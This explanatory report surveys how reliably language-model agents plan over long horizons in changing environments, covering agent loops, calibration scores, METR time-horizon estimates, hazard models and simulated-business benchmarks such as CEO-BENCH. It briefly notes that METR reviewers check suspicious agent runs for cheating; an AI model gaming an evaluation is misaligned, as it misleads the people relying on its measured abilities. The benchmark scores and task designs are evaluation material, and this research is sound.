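# Reliability of language-model planning over long horizons in changing environments

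## What would it mean for a language model's long-range plan to be reliable?

Long-horizon planning means choosing a sequence of actions whose results depend on one another and arrive over many steps or a long time. Language models, which are programs trained to predict text, now do this when developers connect them to software tools. They write code, search the web, place orders or run simulated businesses for hundreds of steps. Prices, tools, rules and facts can change in the meantime, so a plan that was sound when the model wrote it may be wrong three months later.

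Engineers define reliability relative to stated conditions. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence. The evidence is valid only while those conditions stay materially the same, so a new model, document collection or tool can invalidate it. Conditions seldom stay the same throughout a long-range plan, so their description has to include the kinds of change that the planner should cope with.

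Suppose a small shop sells 100 lamps a month at £20 each. Supplier A charges £8 a lamp and supplier B charges £11. In January, a language model plans to buy 100 lamps from A every month that year, for a forecast profit of £14,400. In April, A doubles its price to £16. If the shop follows the original plan, the year's profit is £7,200. If the model responds to April's invoice by moving the orders to B from May, the profit is £11,200.

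### The agent loop

An agent is a language model run in a loop, repeatedly acting through tools and reading the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Software assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. If the model asks to use a tool, the software runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model replies with a final message instead of a tool request.

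The software around the model is the harness (some researchers call it a scaffold). In the shop, the harness might offer separate tools for fetching the price list, counting the stock and placing an order. One complete attempt at a task is a run, and the full record of its actions and observations is a trajectory.

Inside this loop, a plan is just more text in the prompt. Codex includes a tool named update_plan that lets the model revise its plan, but a revised plan appears only if the model writes one. The prompt also keeps growing, and every model has a context window, a maximum amount of text that it can process in one query. When the prompt passes a set length, Codex replaces the conversation so far with a shorter list of items. When a setting changes partway through, Codex generally appends a new message instead of editing the old one, so that it can reuse earlier computation. The prompt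 then contains both outdated and current statements, like January's £8 and April's £16 in the shop's records, and the model has to use the later one.

A language model's internal parameters normally stay fixed during use, so its ability to adapt depends heavily on what the prompt contains. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey of agents that adapt through their context, treats the component that selects this context as "a policy in its own right". If a summary keeps the line "buy from A" but drops April's price, the model no longer has the information it needs to adapt.

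*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies control engineers' distinction between open-loop and closed-loop systems to agents. An open-loop agent receives one observation at the start and carries out a fixed sequence of actions. A closed-loop agent receives a new observation at each step and can adjust. The shop that keeps buying from A all year is running open-loop because it doesn't adjust its purchases in response to its invoices, even though they arrive on time.

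Replanning can make a large difference. *VLCP* (2026) describes a system in which a model that handles images and text writes control code for a simulated robot. The system completed 35.1% of tasks when the model rewrote its code every 50 steps using a new observation, and almost none when it wrote the code only once, at the start. The sample was small (the interval around 35.1% runs from 24.0% to 48.1%), but both versions used the same tasks, model and simulator, so the gap comes from the replanning.

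More frequent replanning is not necessarily better, because each new plan is another chance to make a mistake. *Using Language Models as Closed-Loop High-Level Planners for Robotics Applications* (2025) notes the general belief that frequent replanning makes behaviour more robust, but says it is unclear whether this holds for language models, which make reasoning errors of their own.

### A world that changes and is only partly visible

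The formal picture needs four ingredients. At each time t the world is in a state sₜ, which the agent cannot see in full. For the shop, sₜ includes the lamps actually on the shelves, what customers want and how supplier A's own costs are moving. The agent receives an observation oₜ, such as a stock count or an invoice, and takes an action aₜ, such as an order. The world then moves to a new state with probability

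Pₜ(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ),

which reads: the chance of the next state, given the present state and the action. An agent that uses its experience chooses each action from the history hₜ of everything it has observed and done, written π(aₜ | hₜ). An open-loop agent chooses from the first observation alone, π(aₜ | o₀).

Partial observability means that the agent sees only indirect or noisy evidence of the true state. Non-stationarity means that the probabilities themselves depend on time, which the subscript on P expresses. Li and colleagues write P without the subscript, so in their model the same action in the same state always has the same odds of each outcome. The survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* counts an environment as non-stationary if any part that matters for decisions changes, including rewards, goals, constraints and the meaning of actions. The meaning of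 an action would change if, for example, the shop's order command used to buy single lamps but began to buy boxes of six.

The supplier's price rise is a mild case in one respect, because the shop did nothing to provoke it. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses the term passive non-stationarity for change that does not depend on the agent's behaviour. Prices are also steady before and after the rise, a pattern the same review calls piecewise stationarity.

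Even so, past experience can mislead. Suppose the agent estimates A's price by averaging its invoices. After April the average is £10, still below B's £11, so the agent stays with A in May. The average reaches £11.20 only after May's invoice, so the agent switches a month late, which costs £500. An agent can also err by assuming that current conditions will last. *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes, a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines a "snapshot" as a model that freezes the rules at their present values. January's forecast of £14,400 relied on a snapshot, as does any plan made in April that assumes A's price will stay at £16.

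The distinction between hidden facts and changing rules depends partly on how the environment is described. *Forager* (2026), a test environment for agents that keep learning, treats non-stationary rewards as a form of partial observability, because whatever drives the change is hidden from the agent. If the state included supplier A's finances, the price rise might follow from constant rules. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025) points out that an agent's faulty perception can also look like change when the world has stayed the same, as when a broken stock counter makes sales appear to collapse.

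### What "long" can mean

Three different quantities go by the name of length, and a system may handle one well and another badly.

Dependent steps are actions that build on earlier ones. Repairing the shop's website might take 200 of them in an hour, since each command relies on the state the previous one left. A task can also involve a lot of text but few steps. Checking a 3,000-line stock list against the invoices requires a great deal of reading and perhaps one decision. The restocking plan needs only twelve orders and little reading, but its consequences take months to appear. If the shop buys its Christmas stock in August, it learns in January whether that was wise.

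*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of more than 1,500 papers on long-running agents, similarly distinguishes long-horizon tasks from long-context models, and distinguishes both from long-term memory, which is a property of the whole system. A harness can fit a task of many steps into a short context window by summarising as it goes, and a model with a very large window may keep nothing from one session to the next. Here, horizon means how far a task extends, either in dependent steps or in the delay between a decision and its consequences. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports a time horizon that measures agents rather than tasks. It is the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent succeeds at a stated rate, such as 50%.

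A long horizon also makes failures harder to diagnose. Chen and colleagues observe that a single pass-or-fail result at the end becomes less informative as the horizon grows. The shop's annual profit of £7,200 does not show whether the January plan, the April order or a December markdown was at fault.

### Three demands on a planner

A reliable planner gives the same plan when nothing relevant differs, changes the plan when something relevant does, and states a confidence that matches how often its plans succeed.

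Consistency across repeated runs can be measured directly. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) take their categories from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and score consistency separately from average success. They run each task several times, find the share p of runs that succeed, and compute (2p − 1)². The score is 1 if every run ends the same way, 0.36 if 80% succeed, and 0 if half do. A planner that fails every run also scores 1, so the score means little without the success rate. They also compare the actions in different runs and their order, and test whether success survives a reworded instruction, a changed date format or a reordered list of data fields. For example, a planner should not choose a supplier because it is listed first in a table.

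Most of these tests change a task's surroundings without changing its correct result. Testing whether a plan changes when it should requires the opposite, a change in the facts that makes the old plan wrong. A difference is relevant if it alters which plan is best. If A had raised its price to £10, the shop should have kept buying from A and lowered its profit forecast, but at £16 it has to switch suppliers. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* proposes that a test should show competence before the shift, the immediate drop after it, the speed of recovery, and whether the agent can reuse what it knew if the old conditions return. For the shop, this means measuring profit in the first three months, the fall in profit in April, the number of months until orders move to B, and whether they move back if A's price returns to £8.

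When evidence is noisy, a model that responds more quickly to real changes is also more likely to revise its plan needlessly, since one high invoice may be a clerical error or a passing spike. Suppose the model must choose May's supplier. Buying from B saves £500 that month if A's price stays at £16, but loses £300 if it falls back to £8. If q is the probability that the rise will last, B is the better choice when 500q is greater than 300(1 − q), which is when q exceeds 37.5%. A model that puts q at 20% when such rises last half the time will order from A when B is the better choice, even if the rest of its reasoning is sound. The model's confidence therefore affects what it orders, as well as informing the shop's owner.

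A system should also be able to stop work when its confidence is low. Pan and colleagues count it as reliable behaviour when the system detects that its reasoning lacks support and passes the matter to a person.

### How to score stated confidence

Calibration means that a model's stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 80% of the plans it rates at 80% should succeed. Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to attempts that succeed than to attempts that fail, and a model can have it without being calibrated, or the reverse.

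The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts N attempts into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and actual success rate in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of attempts n in its group:

ECE = Σ (n / N) × |success rate − mean confidence|.

If a model gives each of ten plans an 80% chance of success and five succeed, all ten fall into one group, and the gap between the actual and predicted success rates is |0.5 − 0.8|, or 30 percentage points.

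The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 1 means every success outranked every failure, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The formula Rabanser and colleagues print gives no credit for ties, but the figures below follow the common convention of counting each tie as half.

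A third measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better, and it reflects calibration and discrimination together. Here are three imaginary models, each with ten plans of which five succeed:

| Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for every plan | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.34 |
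| 50% for every plan | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 90% for the five successes, 80% for the five failures | 0.45 | 1 | 0.325 |

The model that answers 50% every time is perfectly calibrated and has the best Brier score of the three, yet its ratings cannot help the owner decide which plan to check. The model in the last row is badly overconfident, but it ranks the plans without error, so an owner who knew its record could reject every plan rated below 85%. Rescaling the ratings can correct poor calibration, but if every plan has the same rating, the AUROC stays at 0.5 because the rescaled ratings are still identical.

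All these scores need many outcomes. A year-long plan produces only one result a year, which is one reason researchers test agents in simulated businesses that compress months into hours. A rating also applies only to the time when the model gave it, so an 80% rating given in January does not estimate the plan's chances after April's invoice.

### Planning puzzles and what they leave out

Early tests of planning in language models used fixed puzzles, such as Blocksworld, in which the task is to rearrange blocks into given stacks. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 produced working plans for about 12% of such puzzles on average and about 34% in Blocksworld with three to five blocks. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports results on much harder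 tasks, with up to 477 blocks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360, more than the best specialised planning program (234) and GPT-5 (205). It still solved 231 when random strings replaced all the meaningful names.

Results differ sharply between models. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested models without outside planning software on four sets of puzzles from the PlanBench collection. Gemini 3 Flash scored 97% to 99%, while GPT-5.4 scored 7% to 49%. Another language model judged these plans, whereas Corrêa and colleagues checked each plan with a formal validator.

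High scores on these puzzles are weak evidence that a model can adapt its plan when conditions change. The prompt gives every rule and the full starting position, each action always has its stated effect, and nothing moves unless the planner moves it, so it is enough to write a plan once and follow it blindly. The equivalent for the shop would be planning the year in January with all twelve months' prices already given.

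*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) includes a replanning test, but the prompt describes the unexpected change to the model. This is like telling the shop's agent that A now charges £16 and asking for a new plan. It tests whether the agent can revise the plan, but not whether it would notice the new price on an invoice and judge that it matters.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, criticised this "clean interface" and built a grid game without one. The agent must collect key fragments and leave through a door, but it sees only a five-by-five window of squares, some tiles have undisclosed effects, observations contain errors, and conditions shift every 25 steps. GPT-5.2, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash succeeded in 22% to 50% of runs, depending on the model and grid size. These rates combine all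 the difficulties, and the agent could learn of a shift from the game's log when it happened, so they do not measure the ability to notice change on its own. A test of that ability needs a change that shows up only in ordinary observations, as the supplier's new price does.

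## How does the chance of success change as a task gets longer?

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, it is about 90%. In general, an agent with success rate p per step completes n steps with probability pⁿ, so small differences in p become large ones over a long task. The 200 commands that repair the lamp shop's website would all succeed 13% of the time at 99% per step, and 82% of the time at 99.9%. The chance of success falls to one half after 69 steps at 99% per step and after 693 steps at 99.9%, so an agent with a tenth of the error rate can complete a task about ten times longer with the same chance of success.

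This calculation holds only if the agent cannot recover from a mistake. Suppose it makes a mistake on 1% of steps but notices and fixes nine in ten of those mistakes. Then only 0.1% of steps do lasting damage, and its chance of completing 100 steps goes back up to 90%.

The arithmetic also assumes that errors are independent. An agent that misread its instructions in 63% of runs and never erred otherwise would finish 37% of 100-step tasks, the same share as the agent with 99% accuracy per step. But it would also finish only 37% of ten-step tasks, while the other agent would finish 90%.

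One mistake can also make the next more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha and colleagues (2025) gave models the plan and facts needed for a task, so they only had to carry out the plan. The models erred more often when the prompt contained their own earlier errors. Larger models were no less prone to this, but reasoning before each answer, as the leading models now do, reduced it. The effect cannot cause the first error in a run, but it matters for tasks where the agent could still recover from one.

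### How METR fits a time horizon

Steps are hard to count in real work, because one agent may write in a single command what another writes in ten. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* instead measures a task's length by human working time. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate. The agent attempts each task six times independently, for about 1,000 runs in all, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

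METR then fits a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of human time. Written in terms of the time t itself, the curve is

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where S(t) is the predicted success rate, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the formula gives one half. Setting S(t) to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h × 4^(−1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1, and less than a quarter if β is smaller.

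A two-hour horizon refers to how long the task takes a person, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times come from people new to the project, so a two-hour task is closer to what a new hire does in two hours than to what an experienced employee does. METR counts only coherent tasks that are hard to split up, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as one-hour tasks, not as a thousand-hour task.

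### The latest horizons

In March 2026, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* gave the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the figure literally because the suite had far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and the human completion times for the long ones were more often guesses.

The estimate also depended on how METR fitted the curve. It was 14 hours 30 minutes in February, before METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model. The correction lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20% and earlier ones by less. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

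By June the problem was worse. Before Claude Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to find an upper limit to what it could do, but could not set one. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. It also misread nuanced instructions in difficult tasks, and METR judged it unlikely to be able to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

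On 20 November 2026, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new suite includes much longer tasks. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Faisal also gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months for the horizon, whereas in January METR (2026) had calculated 196 days for the whole period since GPT-2.

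The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated METR's calculation with the uncertainty in the human times included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. But counting the attempts in which people failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

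### A half-life for agents

A 50% horizon is of little use to a shop that needs nearly every order to be right. Estimating the 99% horizon from the 50% one requires knowing how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) makes the simplest proposal, borrowed from survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last before they fail.

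Its central quantity is the hazard, the chance of failing in the next minute given that nothing has failed so far. Ord supposed that each agent has a constant hazard λ per minute of human working time. The success rate then decays exponentially, like a radioactive sample:

S(t) = e^(−λt).

The 50% horizon is the agent's half-life, ln 2 / λ. The horizon at any other success rate p is −ln p / λ, so

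horizon at p ÷ horizon at 50% = ln p / ln 0.5.

The ratio of task length to half-life is 0.322 for an 80% success rate and 0.0145 for 99%. An agent with a half-life of 12 hours would complete tasks of about 3.9 hours 80% of the time and tasks of about 10 minutes 99% of the time. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, shortens the achievable task length about tenfold.

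Under the model, an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The model gives the same chance of success for a 60-minute task whether it is treated as one piece or as six ten-minute pieces. Ord took the model's good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks which all have to succeed, and that agents in early 2025 were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

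It also implies that the 99% horizon reaches a given length about six doublings after the 50% horizon does. That delay is nearly four years at the 2025 doubling time of seven months, and under two years if the doubling time is 3.6 months.

Ord compared the exponential curve with METR's by eye. The exponential curve fitted some models better and others worse, and did about as well overall with one adjustable parameter instead of two. Ord called for a formal comparison and for tests on other kinds of task.

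The 80% horizons provide a rough check. Ord gives both horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives both for GPT-5, taken from METR's report on the model. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 are from February 2026, before the correction.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon if the hazard were constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 19 min |
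| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 44 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 4 h 40 min |

The oldest model is close to the prediction, and Ord considered the difference within the margin of error. The newest model falls short by a factor of more than four. But both horizons come from the same fitted curve, so an error in its slope would distort their ratio.

The slope may be wrong. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose in nearly a straight line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Between 2 and 30 minutes, a small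 change in measured success also changes the estimated horizon a lot, and GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes is in this range.

The 10-minute horizon for 99% success is an extrapolation, with no measured value to check it against. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

### Does the hazard fall as the task goes on?

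An 80% horizon that is short compared with the 50% horizon suggests that agents do much of their failing early. Analysts describe this with a Weibull curve, which adds one number, the shape κ, to the exponential:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ).

Here s only sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if κ is 1, falls as the task proceeds if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Hamilton (2026) fitted Weibull curves and found a shape between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. The human figure fits a pattern Ord had noticed in METR's data. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, their success rate would fall to about 0.4% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. A Weibull curve with shape 0.37 gives 22% at 12 hours.

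The shape matters a lot to anyone planning around an agent. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, lowering the shape from 1 to 0.6 cuts the 80% horizon from 3.9 hours to 1.8 and the 99% horizon from 10 minutes to 37 seconds. The agent would do better on very long tasks, completing 20% of 48-hour tasks instead of 6%.

Ord changed position in 2026 and concluded, in a passage Zhao quotes, that agents' hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". If so, an agent that has worked on a job for hours without failing deserves more trust for the rest of it than it did at the start.

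### How a mixture of tasks imitates a falling hazard

In a November 2026 paper, Zhao argues that the curve cannot support this conclusion. METR's short and long tasks are different tasks, and some are harder per hour than others. Models fail the hard ones early, so the tasks that remain are increasingly the easy ones.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 tasks, an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour on half of the tasks and a 30% chance on the other half. These chances never change.

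| Hours completed | 90% tasks still on course | 30% tasks still on course | Share that survived the latest hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | |
| 1 | 450 | 150 | 60% |
| 2 | 405 | 45 | 75% |
| 3 | 365 | 14 | 84% |

No task's hazard changed, so an agent two hours into one of the 30% tasks is as likely to fail in the next hour as it was in the first. Someone who saw only the last column would wrongly conclude that the agent became more dependable as it worked.

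Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao shows that a curve of METR's form with slope β can arise from any Weibull shape of at least β within the individual tasks, if the tasks differ in difficulty in the right way. GPT-5's two horizons imply a β of about 0.8, so its curve is compatible with a hazard that falls slightly, stays constant or rises steeply within each task. When Zhao simulated tasks of varying difficulty, each with a constant hazard, a Weibull fit gave a shape of 0.53, lower than any that Hamilton reported for the leading models.

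METR's results suggest that the tasks differ a great deal. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. When this agent has a 50% chance of success at two hours, the outcome therefore depends largely on which task it gets. Zhao cites an analysis by Moss (2026) in which allowing for such differences changed the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten.

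### What repeated runs add

Running each task more than once, as Rabanser and colleagues do to score consistency, also helps to separate the two explanations. In the imaginary set above, 45% of two-hour runs succeed. If all the tasks were alike and the hazard fell, two runs of the same task would both succeed 20% of the time (0.45²). But if half the tasks have an 81% chance of success over two hours and half have a 9% chance, both runs succeed 33% of the time, because a task completed on the first run is probably one of the easy ones.

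With a constant hazard, two runs of a task both succeed as often as one run of a task twice as long. In the example, single runs of four-hour tasks also succeed 33% of the time. If the hazard within each task has Weibull shape k, the equivalent single task is 2^(1/k) times as long, which is more than double for a falling hazard and less than double for a rising one. For four runs, the factor is 4^(1/k).

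METR's data contain about six runs per task, so analysts have tried this. Merlet Echavarría (2026), cited by Zhao, calculated that the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time is 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon, averaged over models. A constant hazard would make it four times shorter. By Zhao's rule, the result corresponds to a shape of about 1.6, which means the hazard rises within each task, the opposite of Ord's 2026 conclusion. An anonymous paper that uses repeated runs differently also finds shapes above 1.

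These estimates assume that runs of the same task are independent and that long tasks are no harder per hour than short ones. They also rely on what Zhao calls the prefix assumption, that the first hour of an eight-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. METR's data cannot show whether this is true, because they contain only whether the agent finished, and each task has only one length. One can draw a single survival curve through the results as long as success falls with length, whatever happened early in the long tasks.

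### The same steps in a longer task

Testing the prefix assumption requires giving a model the same task at two lengths and checking its results at the same point in both. Zhao built such a test from simple arithmetic. The model receives a starting digit and two lists of numbers. At each step, it must multiply the previous result by the next number in one list, add the next number in the other, and report the new result. The 24-step version is the first 24 steps of the 48-step version, so any difference in accuracy on those steps comes from the longer task around them.

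In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted 100 such problems eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, and in 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. If length made no difference, the model should have done better on the short version about as often as on the long one. It did better on the short version for 65 problems, on the long version for 17, and equally well on both for 18.

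The prefix assumption also failed in three further experiments on fresh problems. With Qwen3-8B, the loss on the shared steps was between 9.5 and 15.5 percentage points. With gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, it was 31.5 points when the task grew from 48 steps to 96. Because the assumption failed, a shape calculated from finished tasks, such as the 1.6 above, may exaggerate how fast the hazard rises within a run. On Qwen3-8B, methods that used only final results did give steeper shapes than methods that tracked errors within each run.

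The hazard still rose within the runs. Zhao tested this with a comparison that doesn't need the prefix assumption. If the hazard on each problem were constant or falling, the chance of completing all 48 steps would be at least the square of the chance of completing the first 24. The success rate was 49.5 percentage points below that minimum in the first experiment, and 13.2 points below the corresponding minimum in the experiment with gpt-oss-20b, at 96 steps. So on at least some problems, the models made errors at a higher rate in the second half of the run than in the first.

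Together, the two effects make a forecast based on short tasks badly wrong. Qwen3-8B completed 87% of the 24-step tasks in the first experiment. If the hazard were constant, it would have completed at least 76% of the 48-step tasks, but Zhao's figures imply that it completed at most 22%. The horizon residual, which is the difference between the result on long tasks and the result predicted from short ones, is therefore at least 54 percentage points here.

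In one experiment with Qwen3-8B, most of the extra errors on the shared steps came after step 18. The two versions were equally accurate up to step 6 and differed by 2 percentage points at step 18. Among runs that were still correct at that point, the model made an error on steps 19 to 24 in 1.8% if the task was about to end and in 13.4% if it had 24 more steps to go.

Much of the loss came from the length of the lists in the prompt. To separate the amount of input from the amount of work, Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the long lists but asked for only the first 24 results. Longer lists lowered accuracy by 11.5 points, and asking for more steps lowered it by 1.3. Adding a sentence that told the model where to stop raised accuracy by 3.3 points, so the total loss was 9.5 points. For gpt-oss-20b, the lists explained about half of the loss, and asking for more steps also lowered accuracy. The effect appeared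 even when each sum was independent of the one before, so it does not require one error to cause the next.

The longer lists added only 144 tokens (the word fragments models read) to Qwen3-8B's prompt, far fewer than an agent using tools adds during a long task. But Zhao's models are small and answered in one go, without tools to check their work, so the loss may be very different in size for the leading agents.

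## How do models fare when they run a simulated business or betting account for months?

Zhao's sums have one right answer at each step, and nothing changes while the model works. In a business, a choice that looks sensible at the time can ruin the company months later. To study this, researchers put agents in charge of a simulated business or betting account and measure how much money is left at the end.

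Vending-Bench, which Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs published in February 2025, was an early example. The agent ordered stock, set prices and paid a daily fee for one vending machine. Each task was easy, but every model had runs that went wrong. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or turned to irrelevant problems, and they rarely recovered.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a harder version of Vending-Bench. The agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. It searches the web for suppliers and negotiates with them by email. Some suppliers try to cheat it, reliable ones can go out of business, and customers may demand refunds at any time.

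新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12*, a Chinese news report from mid-November 2026, gave Gemini 4 Carbon's final balance as $16,484 and GPT-6 Astra's as $15,515. Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th with $9,628. According to Andon Labs, the best models tend to use their tools at a steady rate all year and find goods at good prices. The leading models no longer fail partway through, so the differences between them depend more on how well they buy and sell.

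### A software company for 500 days

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) simulates a more complicated business. The agent runs NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software subscriptions. It starts with $1 million and no customers, and its score is the cash it holds after 500 days. If its cash falls below zero, the company goes bankrupt and the run ends. The agent writes Python programs that call 34 tools, for example to set prices, buy advertising, fund research or negotiate with large customers. It can also search a business database of 19 tables.

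The simulator contains 26 groups of customers, and each customer has its own budget and standards. An individual customer with enough money accepts a subscription if

perceived quality ≥ required quality at that price,

where the required quality rises with the price. The agent sees neither quantity. It sees who subscribed, who cancelled and what some customers posted on a simulated social network, and has to work out whether the product is too poor or too expensive.

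Both sides of the inequality change during the run. Customers' tastes drift, faster in some groups than in others. The economy goes through booms and slumps, but the agent receives only average figures, after a delay. Competitors occasionally launch better products, which raises the quality customers expect.

Competitors' launches are partly a response to the agent. Each launch raises expectations by at least a random fraction, between 0.2 and 0.5, of the general quality improvement that the agent has built up and competitors have not yet matched. If the agent is 10 points ahead, the next launch cancels at least 2 to 5 of those points. Improvements aimed at one customer group are harder to copy. The launches are therefore not passive non-stationarity, unlike the economic cycle, which the agent cannot affect.

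Costs and income also arrive at different times. The agent pays for advertising at once, collects subscription fees on each customer's billing date, and waits days or weeks for research that may achieve little. In Claude Fable 5's best run, cash fell to about $626,000 by day 30 and later grew to $12.6 million, so the first month's results were a poor guide to how the plan would turn out.

By July 2026, Chen and colleagues had run 16 models three times each. These are some of the results:

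| Model | Bankrupt runs | Final cash in best run | Mean days survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 of 3 | $12,630,078 | 462 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 of 3 | $11,313,982 | 294 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 of 3 | $2,399,209 | 378 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 of 3 | $365,346 | 500 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 of 3 | $75,126 | 500 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 of 3 | $70,620 | 414 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 3 | $33,260 | 401 |
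| Grok 4.20 | 3 of 3 | $0 | 36 |
| Rule-based baseline | | $15,756,408 | 500 |

Only the first three models made a profit in any run. Across all 16 models, 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy.

Results varied widely between runs of the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol made more than $10 million in one run and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two. Every run used the same random seed, and the simulator keeps separate random streams for its different parts, so most of this variation comes from the model's own choices. Ranking models by their best run therefore favours models with erratic results. Qwen 3.7 Max never went bankrupt, but it lost almost two-thirds of its money even in its best run.

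### A fixed plan that beat every model

The rule-based baseline does not use a language model. It sets its prices once and targets a single customer group. It spends $6,000 a day on improving the product for that group and, from day 20, $750 a day on advertising to it. It also spends $200 a day on general development, and its spending on support rises with the number of subscribers. Once a week, it can move its computing capacity up or down one level to match recent use. If cash falls to $100,000, it stops paying for development and advertising. It does no market research and never reads social media.

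This program finished with 25% more cash than the best run of any model, but the comparison favours the program. Chen and colleagues tried 24 versions of its rules on the same random seed used for the models, and reported the best one. The program also picks the most effective advertising channel by reading a table in the simulator that the models cannot see. A fairer baseline would have its rules chosen on some seeds and tested on others, and would have to find the best channel without the table.

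Even with these advantages, its success shows that a company with the right customers and prices can prosper for 500 days while hardly reacting to anything. A model may therefore have gone bankrupt because it chose the wrong customers in the first month, not because it missed a change in the market.

Chen and colleagues also estimate that a company could finish with as much as $2.2 billion. They assume that it wins and keeps all 26 customer groups at the highest prices those groups would pay, then roughly halve the result to allow for delays and lost customers. No one has shown a strategy that comes close, so the estimate means only that a much larger profit may be possible.

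### What the better runs had in common

Each week, the agent had to forecast its cash four weeks ahead. Over the first four weeks of the simulation, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made much smaller errors than Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20. The two Claude models also put a larger share of their advertising money into the best channel for each customer group. Spreading the money at random would put 20% there, and the other three models put in less than that.

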